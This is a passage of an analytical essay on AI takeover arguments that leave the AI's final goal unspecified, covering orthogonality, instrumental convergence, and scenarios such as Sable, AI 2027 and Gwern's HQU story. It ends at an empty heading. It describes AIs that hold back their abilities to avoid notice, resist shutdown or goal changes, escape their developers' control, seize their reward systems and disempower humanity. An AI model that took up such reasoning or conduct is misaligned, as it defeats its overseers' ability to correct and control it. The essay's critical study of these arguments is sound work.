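# Leaving the AI's final goal unspecified in arguments for AI takeover

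## Final goals, subgoals and the argument in outline

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control over the world and humans permanently lose it. Since the 2000s, a number of philosophers and computer scientists have argued that this could happen, and many of them don't specify what the AI wants. They often treat its final goal as unknown, or use a deliberately silly example such as making paperclips, and hold that the choice hardly matters. They argue that staying in existence, collecting resources and gaining power help with almost any goal, so even someone who doesn't know a capable AI's final goal can predict that it will try to do these things.

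### Goals, subgoals and utilities

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, illustrates acting on a goal with someone who wants to go to New York and so buys a flight, checks the departure time and gets up early to pack. Suppose this traveller is going there to see a sister, and wants to see her for its own sake. Seeing her is then a final goal. Buying the ticket, getting up early and even being in New York are subgoals, or instrumental goals, which the traveller wants only because they help achieve the final goal. If the sister moved to Boston, the traveller would still want to see her but would no longer want a ticket to New York.

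People with quite different final goals can share subgoals. Two passengers on a 7 a.m. flight both set an alarm, though one is going to a funeral and the other is going to close a business deal. A neighbour who knows only when their flight leaves can predict the alarms. The argument about AI also predicts subgoals without specifying the final goal, but on a far larger scale.

Economists and decision theorists represent what an agent wants with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent seldom knows what an action will lead to, so it also needs a way to compare actions with uncertain outcomes. The standard way is to compare their expected utilities. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In symbols, EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), where A is the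 action and o runs over the outcomes.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker can take an umbrella or leave it at home, and the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but has to carry it (utility 5). Without it, the walker either gets wet (utility 0) or stays dry with free hands (utility 10). Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. A second walker ranks the three outcomes in the same order but assigns them utilities of 4, 2 and 8. For this walker, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker leaves it at home. A choice under uncertainty therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as on the order of preference. Doubling every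 utility, or adding seven to each, would change neither walker's decision.

The same numbers also illustrate a subgoal in this framework. If both walkers consult a forecast that is never wrong, each will take the umbrella on wet days and leave it on dry ones. This raises the first walker's expected utility from 5 to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7, and the second's from 4.4 to 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.6. Both therefore have a reason to look at the forecast, even though neither utility function assigns value to knowing the weather and the two walkers would act differently without a forecast.

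The expected utility formula puts no limit on what an agent can value. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that to say an agent maximises expected utility is to make a substantial assumption about how it pursues its goals, but none about what those goals are. Much of the formal work on unknown goals uses the framework for that reason. The informal argument does not need it, and Carlsmith deliberately avoids relying on it.

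### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), is that in principle "more or less any level of intelligence" can go together with "more or less any final goal". Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, with a possible agent at every point. An extremely intelligent system could care only about the decimals of pi, contrary to the common expectation that a very intelligent machine would want sensible things.

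Much depends here on Bostrom's use of "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, rather than reasonableness in any richer sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought the man irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb at planning, which is what makes an agent effective. Bostrom answers the moral version of the worry in the same way. There may be moral truths that would move anyone who fully understood them, but a machine could plan brilliantly and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires.

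Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very unintelligent system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give an AI any goal they chose. Bostrom suspects that a simple, pointless goal would be easier to build in than anything resembling human values.

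Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent would do, even though its possible goals vary so widely. If its designers are competent, we can predict that it will pursue the goal they intended. If they made it by copying a human brain, it may have inherited that person's motives. Otherwise, we can ask what an agent would have reason to do under any of a wide range of goals. Only this third method works when we know almost nothing about the final goal. Bostrom thinks it works better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice what would help them.

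### The instrumental convergence thesis

The third method originates in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), which appeared online in late 2007 and in a conference volume in February 2008, the date later writers usually give. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", which he defined as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include drives to improve themselves, protect their own utility functions, protect themselves and acquire resources.

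In a talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro considers a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from reaching the switch. It also has a reason to resist changes to its goals. Omohundro compares it to an agent that loves books until an arsonist's suggestion makes it burn them, which is a disaster by its earlier standards. Having more space, time, matter and energy helps with almost any goal. Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, and adds, "I don't care what the goal is".

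Bostrom adopted the underlying idea and made it an explicit thesis. Several instrumental values are convergent, meaning that "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized". From this, Bostrom infers that these values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Hardly anybody feels an urge to file a tax return, yet people with very different goals all file one because the consequences of not filing would interfere with most of what they want.

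Bostrom's list has five entries, and he gives reasons and limits for each. The first is self-preservation. An agent whose goal lies at least partly in the future can usually do more to achieve it by surviving, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. For software, which can make exact copies of itself, the survival of one particular body or program may matter little, as long as its goal persists. The second entry is goal preservation, which Bostrom calls "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to promote its present final goals in the future if it still has them then. It might still rewrite its goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain, or delete a part of its utility function that took up too much storage and was unlikely ever to matter.

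The third subgoal is cognitive enhancement, which covers better reasoning and more information, like the walkers' forecast. In standard models information never has negative value, but in practice gathering it takes time and effort, and an agent with reliable advisers may not bother. Bostrom's example of an animal that cuts back on thinking is the sea squirt, whose larva attaches itself permanently to a suitable rock and then digests part of its own brain. The fourth subgoal is better technology, which lets the agent turn what it has into what it values more efficiently.

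Bostrom discusses resource acquisition last and makes his most ambitious claims about it. With mature technology, matter and energy could serve almost any goal, and launching one self-reproducing space probe could be enough to begin gathering them from a large part of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the rest to run computers that improve its plans for the planet, or to build defences around it. Bostrom restricts the claim to agents that can acquire resources easily and face no serious rivals. For other agents, the losses from expansion may outweigh the gains.

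Power is on neither list. Tarsney notes that the concept plays little explicit part in these early papers, and that later writers used it to group most of the things the papers do mention. A destroyed agent has no power, and resources, information and better reasoning all add to an agent's power. Carlsmith defines power roughly as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective in a given environment, which makes it nearly true by definition that power is useful. Power can also be defined as an agent's ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, which assumes less about its usefulness.

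### The argument in five premises

Put together, these ideas give an argument for expecting a takeover from an AI whose final goal nobody has named:

1. The AI capably pursues final goals.
2. Those goals could be nearly anything, and we cannot say which.
3. For almost any goal, survival, resources and power are useful.
4. An AI for which they are useful will pursue them.
5. It will pursue them far enough to disempower humanity.

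Premise 1 concerns the kind of system at issue. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines planning towards goals in a way that suits present-day neural networks. A system does this if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. It need not contain an explicit list of those outcomes. Carlsmith also requires "strategic awareness", which makes the word "capably" more specific. A system has strategic awareness if the model of the world it plans with could be used to predict such things as what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, plans towards an objective, but its model of the world covers only the board, so its plans cannot include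 gaining power over people, even if that might help it win.

Premise 2 goes further than the orthogonality thesis, which concerns only the goals an AI could have. The premise adds that observers cannot tell which goal a given AI does have. Tarsney's reason is "alignment difficulty", the claim that it is hard to give an AI the values one intends, or at least hard to be confident of having done so before deploying it. If builders could reliably make an AI care about human welfare, or simply dislike power, they could predict its conduct from that and would not need to reason about goals in general.

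The next three premises correspond to claims that *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates. Bostrom joins the first two in a single sentence with the word "implying". Premise 3 matches what Thorstad calls Goal Realization, the claim that certain things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. This claim is about goals and how the world works, so its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone builds an AI. It also needs some way of weighing infinitely many possible goals before "almost any" has a definite meaning. Premise 4 matches Thorstad's Goal Pursuit, which is a prediction about what agents will do. It can be false even when premise 3 is true, since someone may find money useful for nearly everything and still not rob a bank.

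Premise 5, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is about degree. An AI that asks for a little more computing time and one that seizes every power station on Earth are both pursuing resources, but only the second threatens human control. The disempowerment in question is permanent and affects nearly everyone. Carlsmith's own six-premise argument treats the badness of that outcome as a further claim. It also has two premises stating that people will be able to build such systems and will have strong incentives to do so, which the five-premise version takes for granted.

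Malice does not appear in any of the five premises. In a summary quoted on Econlib, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that an AI "doesn't need to specifically hate you to hurt you". People are made of atoms that could be used for something else, and they can switch the AI off. Bostrom makes the same two points in a footnote, where he writes that humans might be threats to such an agent and are certainly physical resources. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a restatement of the argument, develops the point about threats. Because people can override an agent or shut it down, they are a liability to it whatever its goal.

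Carlsmith argues that an indifferent agent with these subgoals would work against the people trying to contain it, unlike the contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. Such an AI also need not be hostile from the start. Bostrom grants that in some situations the best way for an AI to calculate more decimals of pi might be to promote human welfare and behave morally. It would behave this way only until it expected to calculate more decimals by destroying humanity than by continuing to cooperate.

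## How takeover stories treat the AI's goal

The best-known writers who describe an AI takeover step by step differ in how much they say about what the AI wants. Bostrom uses arbitrary goals that could be replaced with others. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares leave the goal open in the long story about an AI named Sable in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, sketches part of its AI's motives, and a supplement lists other goals the AI might have had.

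### Placeholder goals

Bostrom gives three possible goals for an imaginary superintelligence: making as many paperclips as possible, calculating decimals of pi forever, and counting the grains of sand on Boracay. In the paper's conclusion, he discusses the pi calculator and puts the other two in brackets, as alternatives that would make no difference. He doesn't explain how anyone came to build these machines. None of the three goals involves people, so any harm to people has to come from the subgoals, and the examples serve mainly to show this.

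The goal does matter in one respect, because the AI would turn on humanity only if it could achieve its goal better without humans around. Calculating pi and making paperclips easily meet this condition, since there is always another digit to calculate or paperclip to make. Counting the sand on one island is a finite task, though Bostrom thinks that even an agent with a finite task might keep gathering resources to check its work.

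### A goal left open

Sable's story has much more plot. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a guide to a video retelling, quotes enough of the book to outline it. A company named Galvanic trains Sable and gives it many mathematics problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when the book came out. Sable works on them for sixteen hours, using 200,000 processors. It solves a few and could prove the Riemann hypothesis too, but holds back because a proof would attract more attention than it wants. It later escapes Galvanic's control and builds a version of itself that specialises in biomedicine, and the story goes on to a global pandemic in several waves.

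Readers can understand why Sable holds back without knowing its final goal. Attention might lead Galvanic to change Sable or switch it off, which would be bad for almost any plan it had. Much of the plot works this way, and Yudkowsky and Soares explain the method in *Instrumental Convergence*, a page of the book's online supplement. They compare final goals to drivers' destinations, since nearly all drivers have to stop for fuel wherever they are going. They imagine an AI with anywhere from a hundred to ten million strange preferences, and they don't name any of them.

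Yudkowsky and Soares name many things that the AI would want as a result of its final goal. Besides survival, it would want as few other superintelligences as possible, since each would take a share of the universe's resources. This gives it a reason to stop people from building a competitor. Because the AI doesn't control when people might succeed, it may have to act sooner than it would like. It would prefer a plan that takes a week to one that takes a century, because less can go wrong in a week. It would also prefer plans in which nobody else makes important decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI with these preferences to make itself independent of people and then remove their ability to interfere.

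Yudkowsky and Soares do place some limits on the AI's goal, however. They add that today's humans "being happy and alive and free" would not be the best way to fulfil any of the AI's strange preferences, and they assume that at least some of these preferences are open-ended, so that more resources always help. They accept that a superintelligence could care deeply about people, and say that this is why they write "almost any goal" and not "any goal". Their conclusion that the outcome is "relatively insensitive" to the details of the goal is about AIs that don't care about people at all. Among those AIs, one goal may well be as dangerous as another, but a separate argument is needed for expecting an AI of that kind. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this in *Why did you pick this setup?*, another page of the supplement, where they say that their case rests on the arguments in the first part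 of the book rather than on the story.

### A goal partly described

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of AI systems, each doing more of the research needed to build the next. Agent-4 recognizes that its goals differ from OpenBrain's. Researchers notice signs of this, but with a Chinese rival only two months behind, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4 instead of the company. Over the next two years, AIs come to run most of the economy and the armed forces, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone.

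The AI Futures Project describes Agent-4's motives as a mess of competing drives, roughly to keep doing AI research, keep growing in knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown. Agent-4 has almost no concern for what humans want, much as most people have no concern for what insects want. The AI Futures Project guesses that these drives began in an earlier model, which gathers information and resources in order to be a better assistant. Reasoning back to that purpose every time uses computation and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes this reasoning. The model is left wanting information and resources for their own sake, and Agent-4's more intensive training takes this further.

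*AI 2027* is a different kind of example from Bostrom's because Agent-4 already has influence among its final goals. It would therefore seek influence even if influence weren't useful for anything else. The scenario illustrates how a takeover might go, but it gives little direct support to the claim that an AI with nearly any goal would attempt one.

That claim does appear in the AI Futures Project's story, as part of the AI's own reasoning. To build a successor that shares its goals, Agent-4 has to work out what they are, and it can't easily tell its "real" goals from habits and mere strategies. It puts off most of the question and gives Agent-5 one goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4 by accumulating power and removing threats, with "Details to be figured out along the way". Like the human theorists, Agent-4 doesn't know exactly what the final goal is but is confident that power will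 help.

The details of Agent-5's goals start to matter when it meets the leading Chinese AI, whose goals are somewhat different. The two have to bargain, and they agree on a joint successor that serves them both. The details matter again once humans are out of the way. By 2035 datacentres, laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth, and bioengineered human-like creatures sit in something like offices, approving of the results. A paperclip maximiser would have left a very different planet, and might not have scanned the brains of the dead for later study, as this AI does.

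The scenario has a second ending, in which the company slows down for a few months and its AI turns out to have the goals its developers intended. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that events after that point are otherwise fairly similar, including another deal between the American and Chinese AIs. Much of the plot is therefore the same whichever goal the American AI has, although whether people survive depends on that goal.

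The supplement gives an idea of how unsure the co-authors were. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, discusses six kinds of goal that Agent-4's predecessor, Agent-3, might have. It might follow the company's written specification of how it should behave. It might follow what the developers really meant, where that differs from what they wrote, or it might end up with a distorted version of either. It might pursue reinforcement, meaning high scores in training. It might pursue proxies, which are things that happened to go along with high scores, and Kokotajlo puts convergent subgoals such as knowledge and power in this group. The last category covers everything else, including habits picked up from science fiction and conclusions the AI reaches by moral reasoning of its own. Three co-authors then estimated how likely each kind was to feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour:

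| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reinforcement | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies or convergent subgoals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because an AI can have several goals at once. It might weigh them against each other or follow different goals in different circumstances. The co-authors had to choose for the story, and they gave Agent-4 convergent subgoals as final goals. Lifland remembers them putting the probability of that choice at "maybe 10% or 20%".

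### A story that depends on its goal

The AI in *AI 2027* could have had a number of other goals without much change to the plot. That is harder to say of *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen. Its AI, HQU, learns from a huge range of tasks. Software scores each attempt with a number called the reward, which HQU wants. HQU then reads an old web page about Clippy, an AI that turns on its makers to manufacture paperclips, and begins to suspect that it is in Clippy's position. HQU has no interest in paperclips themselves, but it imagines a Clippy that takes over the computers that set its reward, raises the number, and takes over the world so that nobody can interrupt. HQU predicts that this would bring far more reward than it has ever had.

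In Branwen's story, HQU at first thinks there is only a 0.001% chance that it is Clippy, but that is enough to make it act like Clippy. Branwen gives no figures for the rewards, but suppose that an ordinary task earns 1 and a takeover would earn 10 million. The expected reward from acting like Clippy is then 0.00001 × 10,000,000 = 100, a hundred times the reward for the ordinary task. The expected reward is this large because HQU's goal is to increase a number that can rise almost without limit. An AI that only wanted to finish its current task would have had nothing comparable to gain, and the story would not have led to a takeover.

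Reward is also the candidate that Kokotajlo and his co-authors disagree about most, with estimates from 5% to 50%. Kokotajlo points out that human brains also learn by reinforcement, yet few people apart from drug addicts make reinforcement their aim in life.

### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

One reason for leaving the goal out, or treating it as interchangeable, comes from an analogy with chess. A person playing a much stronger program can be nearly certain of losing, yet can't say which moves the program will make. If they could, they would play as well as it does. The AI Futures Project uses this analogy when its story reaches AIs that outdo the best humans in most fields. Bostrom makes a similar point without the chess. He argues that we can predict that a superintelligence will pursue the convergent subgoals, but not what it will do to achieve them.

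The chess comparison works well for an AI's plans but less well for its goals, because we know the chess program's goal. We expect the program to win because its programmers built it to checkmate its opponent. If they had built it to lose as quickly as possible, greater skill would make it less likely to win.

An AI with an unknown final goal can be compared to a very strong chess player who has made a secret bet about the game. The bet might be that a pawn will reach the far side of the board, or that both rooks will still be there at move 40. We can predict that the player will protect the king without knowing the bet, because an early checkmate would end the game and lose the bet. This prediction holds for many bets, but it fails if the player has bet on losing within twenty moves. To make it, we need some idea of which bets people make, as well as knowing that the player is skilled.

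### Fewer details, higher probability

The other reason, which Lifland gives in the AXRP interview, is that vague claims are more likely to be true, and any specific goal the co-authors chose was bound to be unlikely. A specific claim adds details to a vague one, and the probability that the vague claim and the details are all true can never be higher than the probability of the vague claim alone.

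Suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI takes over, and that if one does, there is a 15% chance that it has Agent-4's particular mix of drives. A story that includes those drives then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.15 = 4.5%. If the writer deletes the drives, the story covers takeovers by AIs with any goal, and its probability is 30%. Criticism of the drives applies only to the 4.5% version.

So far this favours leaving the goal out. But the rule says only that the shorter story is at least as probable as the longer one. It doesn't say that the shorter story is probable, and here it is easy to go wrong. Imagine a reader who finds a story about a paperclip maximiser convincing, and thinks that an AI with that sort of goal would take over with a probability of 80%. Let the chance of an AI having that sort of goal be 15%. The story with its goal then has a probability of 0.15 × 0.8 = 12%. What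 happens when the writer takes the goal out depends on all the other goals the AI might have had:

- If a takeover is 80% likely under each of those as well, the story without a goal has a probability of 80%.
- If a takeover is only 5% likely under the others, the probability is 0.12 + 0.85 × 0.05, or about 16%.

Deleting the goal necessarily raised the probability in both cases. But only in the first case is it reasonable to be as confident in the shorter story as the reader felt while thinking about paperclips. The probability of a takeover is the sum, over all the goals the AI might have, of each goal's probability multiplied by the probability of a takeover given that goal. A writer can leave the goal out and keep the reader's 80% only if the plot works for all the goals left open, or at least for goals that together have nearly all of the probability.

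Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the argument for takeover holds for AIs that don't care about people. It probably doesn't hold for two of the goals listed in *AI 2027*, the written specification and the developers' intentions, and Lifland put each of them at 40%. Those estimates are for Agent-3 and allow for mixtures of goals, so one can't simply subtract them from the chance of a takeover, but they are too large to ignore.

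*AI 2027* deliberately gives a detailed scenario, even though detail makes the scenario less probable. Its team thought that claiming only that a clever enough AI would find some way to win would have lost much of the project's value. Writing out the steps made them notice questions they had missed, and it lets others check later who was right. Lifland, a co-author, adds that one can't get a likely story just by choosing the most likely event at each step. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any one month is that it won't happen, but the chance of going three years without it is only about 33%.

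### Many plans and many goals

Yudkowsky and Soares treat Sable's plans much as they treat its goal. On the page about their choice of setup, they write that Sable has many options and that the story "arbitrarily follows one route among many" to the same endpoint. Any single route would contain details that a critic could call implausible, so they don't want the argument to rest on one. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they add that they could have let Sable become superintelligent almost at once and skipped the middle chapter. They chose a slow version that readers could follow, because a faster one would have felt less plausible.

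This argument seems to me to work better for plans than it would for goals, because an AI can choose between plans and try another if one fails. Suppose it has five plans, each with an independent 30% chance of success. The probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Real plans would not be independent, since one failed attempt could put everyone on guard. Still, an extra plan can hardly hurt, because the AI doesn't have to use it.

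An AI has whatever final goals it has, and it can't try others until it finds one that calls for a takeover. Suppose a takeover is 80% likely under every goal on a list, and there is a 40% chance that the AI has a goal that isn't on the list and wouldn't lead to a takeover. The overall probability is then only 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. But if many AIs with different goals each get a chance, one dangerous goal among them might be enough for a takeover. For a single AI like Sable, we can learn little from a long list of possible goals until we know how likely each one is.

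## Why "almost any goal" needs a measure over goals

To say how likely each goal is, someone has to specify a set of possible goals and divide probability among them. People who state the argument seldom do either. Bostrom wrote of "a wide range of final goals", and Thorstad quotes a stronger wording by Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, that survival and resources help with "almost any final goal". In his computer science doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicts that "most possible formal objectives" would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. These are claims about proportions. "Most" is easy to define for ten goals, but there are infinitely many possible goals, so its meaning depends on how they are weighted.

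### Counting infinitely many goals

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, proves that counting goals can't show that most of them favour one act over another. For any two acts in a single decision whose expected consequences differ, infinitely many possible desires make the first more rational and infinitely many others make the second more rational, because the agent could prefer either act's consequences by any margin. One of Gallow's examples is an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources, because hoarding would delay the milk. Varying the amount of milk gives infinitely many goals like this, and infinitely many goals that favour hoarding are just as easy to construct. Gallow doesn't treat this as an objection to the instrumental convergence thesis, which concerns what an agent is likely to do, but that likelihood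 has to come from something other than a count of goals.

Comparing the two infinities doesn't help either, because the proportion depends on the order in which we list their members. In the usual order, half of the whole numbers seem to be even. If we instead list two odd numbers before each even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on), every whole number still appears exactly once, but only a third seem to be even, however far we follow the list.

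Mathematicians avoid this problem by using a measure, which is a rule that assigns weights to sets without counting their members. A square contains infinitely many points and so does its left half, but the left half has half the area. Sets of goals can have weights in the same way. Suppose an agent gives each of two outcomes a utility between 0 and 1. Each possible utility function is then a point in a square, with one utility on each axis. The functions that favour the first outcome fill the triangle on one side of the diagonal, so by area they make up half the total. But area is only one possible measure. Someone who expects the agent to like the first outcome could put 99% of the weight in that triangle.

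A commenter on *Against Instrumental Convergence*, an online post about what randomly chosen minds would be like, likewise argues that claims about how a "random program" would probably behave are "largely meaningless" without a specific distribution. The commenter's reason is that, for any such claim, one can construct a distribution that makes it true.

When the weights add up to 1, a measure over goals is a probability distribution. In symbols, the sum used earlier to work out the probability of a takeover is

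P(takeover) = Σ P(g) × P(takeover given g),

where g runs over the possible goals. (For a continuous range of goals, an integral replaces the sum.) Arguments about what is useful for a given goal bear only on the second factor. The first factor is the measure.

Suppose for simplicity that there are only three kinds of goal, and that everyone agrees how likely a takeover is under each: 70% for an open-ended goal, 5% for a limited task and 1% for doing what the operators want. Three forecasters who disagree only about P(g) can still end up far apart:

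| Forecaster | Open-ended goal | Limited task | Operators' wishes | P(takeover) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 9% | 1% | 63% |
| B | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 25% |
| C | 5% | 25% | 70% | 5% |

Forecaster B gives the three kinds equal probability, but the result depends on how B divides goals into kinds. B could just as well have divided limited tasks into short and long ones and given each of the four resulting kinds a probability of 25%, which would have made the answer about 20%.

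### An agent that can shut down

The same thing happens if we work directly with utilities instead of sorting goals into kinds. Suppose an AI can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose among k outcomes. We know nothing about what it wants, so we model its utilities for the k + 1 outcomes as independent draws from a single continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each of the k + 1 outcomes is equally likely to have the highest utility. The AI stays on if its favourite is among the k outcomes that require staying on, which has probability k/(k + 1).

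The AI stays on with probability 90% if it has nine outcomes to choose from and 99% if it has 99, regardless of the shape of the distribution.

We can also describe the same AI more coarsely, counting only two outcomes, shutting down and staying on. If we draw one utility for each outcome, the AI stays on with probability 1/2, even though nothing about the AI or its surroundings has changed.

We can also describe shutdown in more detail. Suppose the AI can leave a last message before it switches off, and we count each of m possible messages as a separate outcome. The AI now has k + m possible outcomes and stays on with probability k/(k + m). With nine outcomes for staying on and nine messages, the probability is 1/2 again. With 91 messages it is 9%, so most random goals favour shutting down.

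This works only if the AI can choose the message. If the message were picked at random, the AI would compare its favourite among the nine other outcomes with the average utility of all the messages. With very many messages, that average would be very close to the mean of the distribution. If the distribution is symmetric, all nine other utilities would fall below the mean in only one of 2⁹ = 512 cases, so the AI would almost always stay on.

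### Indifference and Bertrand's paradox

These calculations use the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when no evidence favours one over another. The rule works well for a die, because everyone agrees that it has six faces, but it gives conflicting answers when there are several reasonable ways to divide up the possibilities.

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known example in 1889. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a chord, a straight line from one point on the circle to another, at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? There are at least three ways to choose a random chord:

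- Choose two random points on the circle and join them. If we turn the triangle so that one corner lies on the first point, the chord is longer than a side only when the second point falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.
- Choose a random radius and a random point along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side when the point lies in the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
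- Choose a random point inside the circle and make it the middle of the chord. The chord is longer than a side when the point lies within half a radius of the centre. That region has a quarter of the circle's area, so the probability is 1/4.

All three methods spread probability evenly, but over different things. The calculations for the AI disagree for the same reason.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought that Bertrand's question has a right answer. The circle's size and position aren't given, so the answer shouldn't depend on either, and only the method that gives 1/2 meets this condition. Someone defending the 90% figure for the AI could look for a similar reason to prefer one list of outcomes.

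Turner proposes a measure over goals in *MDPs are not subjective*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, models an environment as a set of states and the actions that lead from one to another. Turner considers the video game Pac-Man with its usual scoring removed. If a ghost kills Pac-Man, the game stays on the same game-over screen forever, whereas survival leads to many other screens, so most ways of assigning scores to screens favour survival. A critic might suggest that the game-over state is really "5 googolplex different terminal states", which would reverse the result. (A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.) Turner replies that this is a false claim about how the program represents what it observes, because the designers determined what input the agent receives, and that fixes the number of states.

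This answer works well for a game in which goals are scores attached to screens, but less well when an AI has goals about things beyond its input. A language model receives text, but if it wanted paperclips, the relevant outcomes would be ways the world could be, and no designer has listed those. How finely the AI itself distinguishes them depends partly on its goal. An AI that doesn't care what its last message is has no reason to treat a thousand possible last messages as a thousand outcomes.

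### End states and whole histories

An AI's goal can also concern only how things end up, such as how many paperclips exist in 2100, or it can concern how they came about, including what the AI itself did. For example, most people who want to climb a mountain would not be satisfied with a helicopter ride to the top.

Gallow calls a decision "small-world" if two different acts could lead to the same outcome. This happens when the descriptions of outcomes leave out at least which act the agent chose. In a "grand-world" decision, the descriptions are detailed enough that each outcome could follow from only one act, so the agent can have preferences about the acts too.

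An agent might have, for each outcome, an act that is certain to produce it, and one further act that might produce any of them. In a small-world decision, no desires make the uncertain act better than all the others, since the agent can always choose the act that guarantees its favourite outcome. In a grand-world decision, the agent might prefer not to know what will happen, and then the uncertain act could be best. Gallow proves that for every available act in a grand-world decision, infinitely many desires make that act better than every alternative.

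Gallow thinks an argument about real AIs should use grand-world decisions. Suppose an AI most wants to calculate digits of pi and could stop calculating to repurpose humanity's atoms. It might prefer to keep calculating. A model that represents only the final number of digits excludes this possibility from the start.

Turner found that what the utilities are about can determine whether random goals favour survival at all. In Turner's example, an agent sees a grid of black and white pixels and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips pixel 1 at the first step, it "dies", which means that nothing it does afterwards affects what it sees. Let the grid have four pixels, and compare flipping pixel 1 at the first step with flipping pixel 2. The formula k/(k + m) from the shutdown example applies here too, with k outcomes available after surviving and m after dying:

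| What the random utilities are about | k | m | Probability of preferring survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final screen | at most 16 | 1 | at most 94% |
| The whole sequence of screens | 4⁴⁹, about 3 × 10²⁹ | 1 | almost 100% |
| The sequence of screens and the agent's own acts | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | 50% |

The tendency to survive disappears in the last row. Turner concludes that the best behaviour for a random utility function of this kind tends to look like random twitching. *MDPs are not subjective* quotes a critic's similar case of a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state of the world includes the blog, every course of action leads to equally many states, and no option gives the student more power than another.

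But the 50% figure depends on how we model death. Turner's dead agent keeps choosing pixels, and the record includes its choices even though they have no effect. A computer without power doesn't choose anything. If death ended the record, there would be one history after dying and 4⁴⁹ after surviving, and almost all random utilities would favour survival again. The example is a better model of an AI that has lost its influence, perhaps because people have stopped reading its messages, than of one that has shut down.

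Defenders of the thesis can also reply that the relevant goals are about the physical world. Any machine maximises some utility function, because one can always assign 1 to histories in which it does exactly what it does and 0 to all others. A robot that only twitches maximises such a function, but few people would call that a goal, and nobody has much reason to build an AI that has it. In the discussion below *Against Instrumental Convergence*, a commenter proposes a narrower class, which includes any agent that "plans to reach imagined futures" and prefers some of them to others. The post's author replies that a chess program could belong to this class and still plan only within its game, as AlphaGo does.

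The appeal to the physical world is a good reason to ignore twitching robots, but not to ignore every goal about an agent's own acts. Many people care about telling the truth or keeping promises as well as about results, and an AI's developers may want it to care about these things too. A goal that includes not deceiving anyone is partly about the agent's own acts, and it might keep an AI from seizing power. Leaving such goals out assumes something about what AIs will want.

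### Four ways to weight goals

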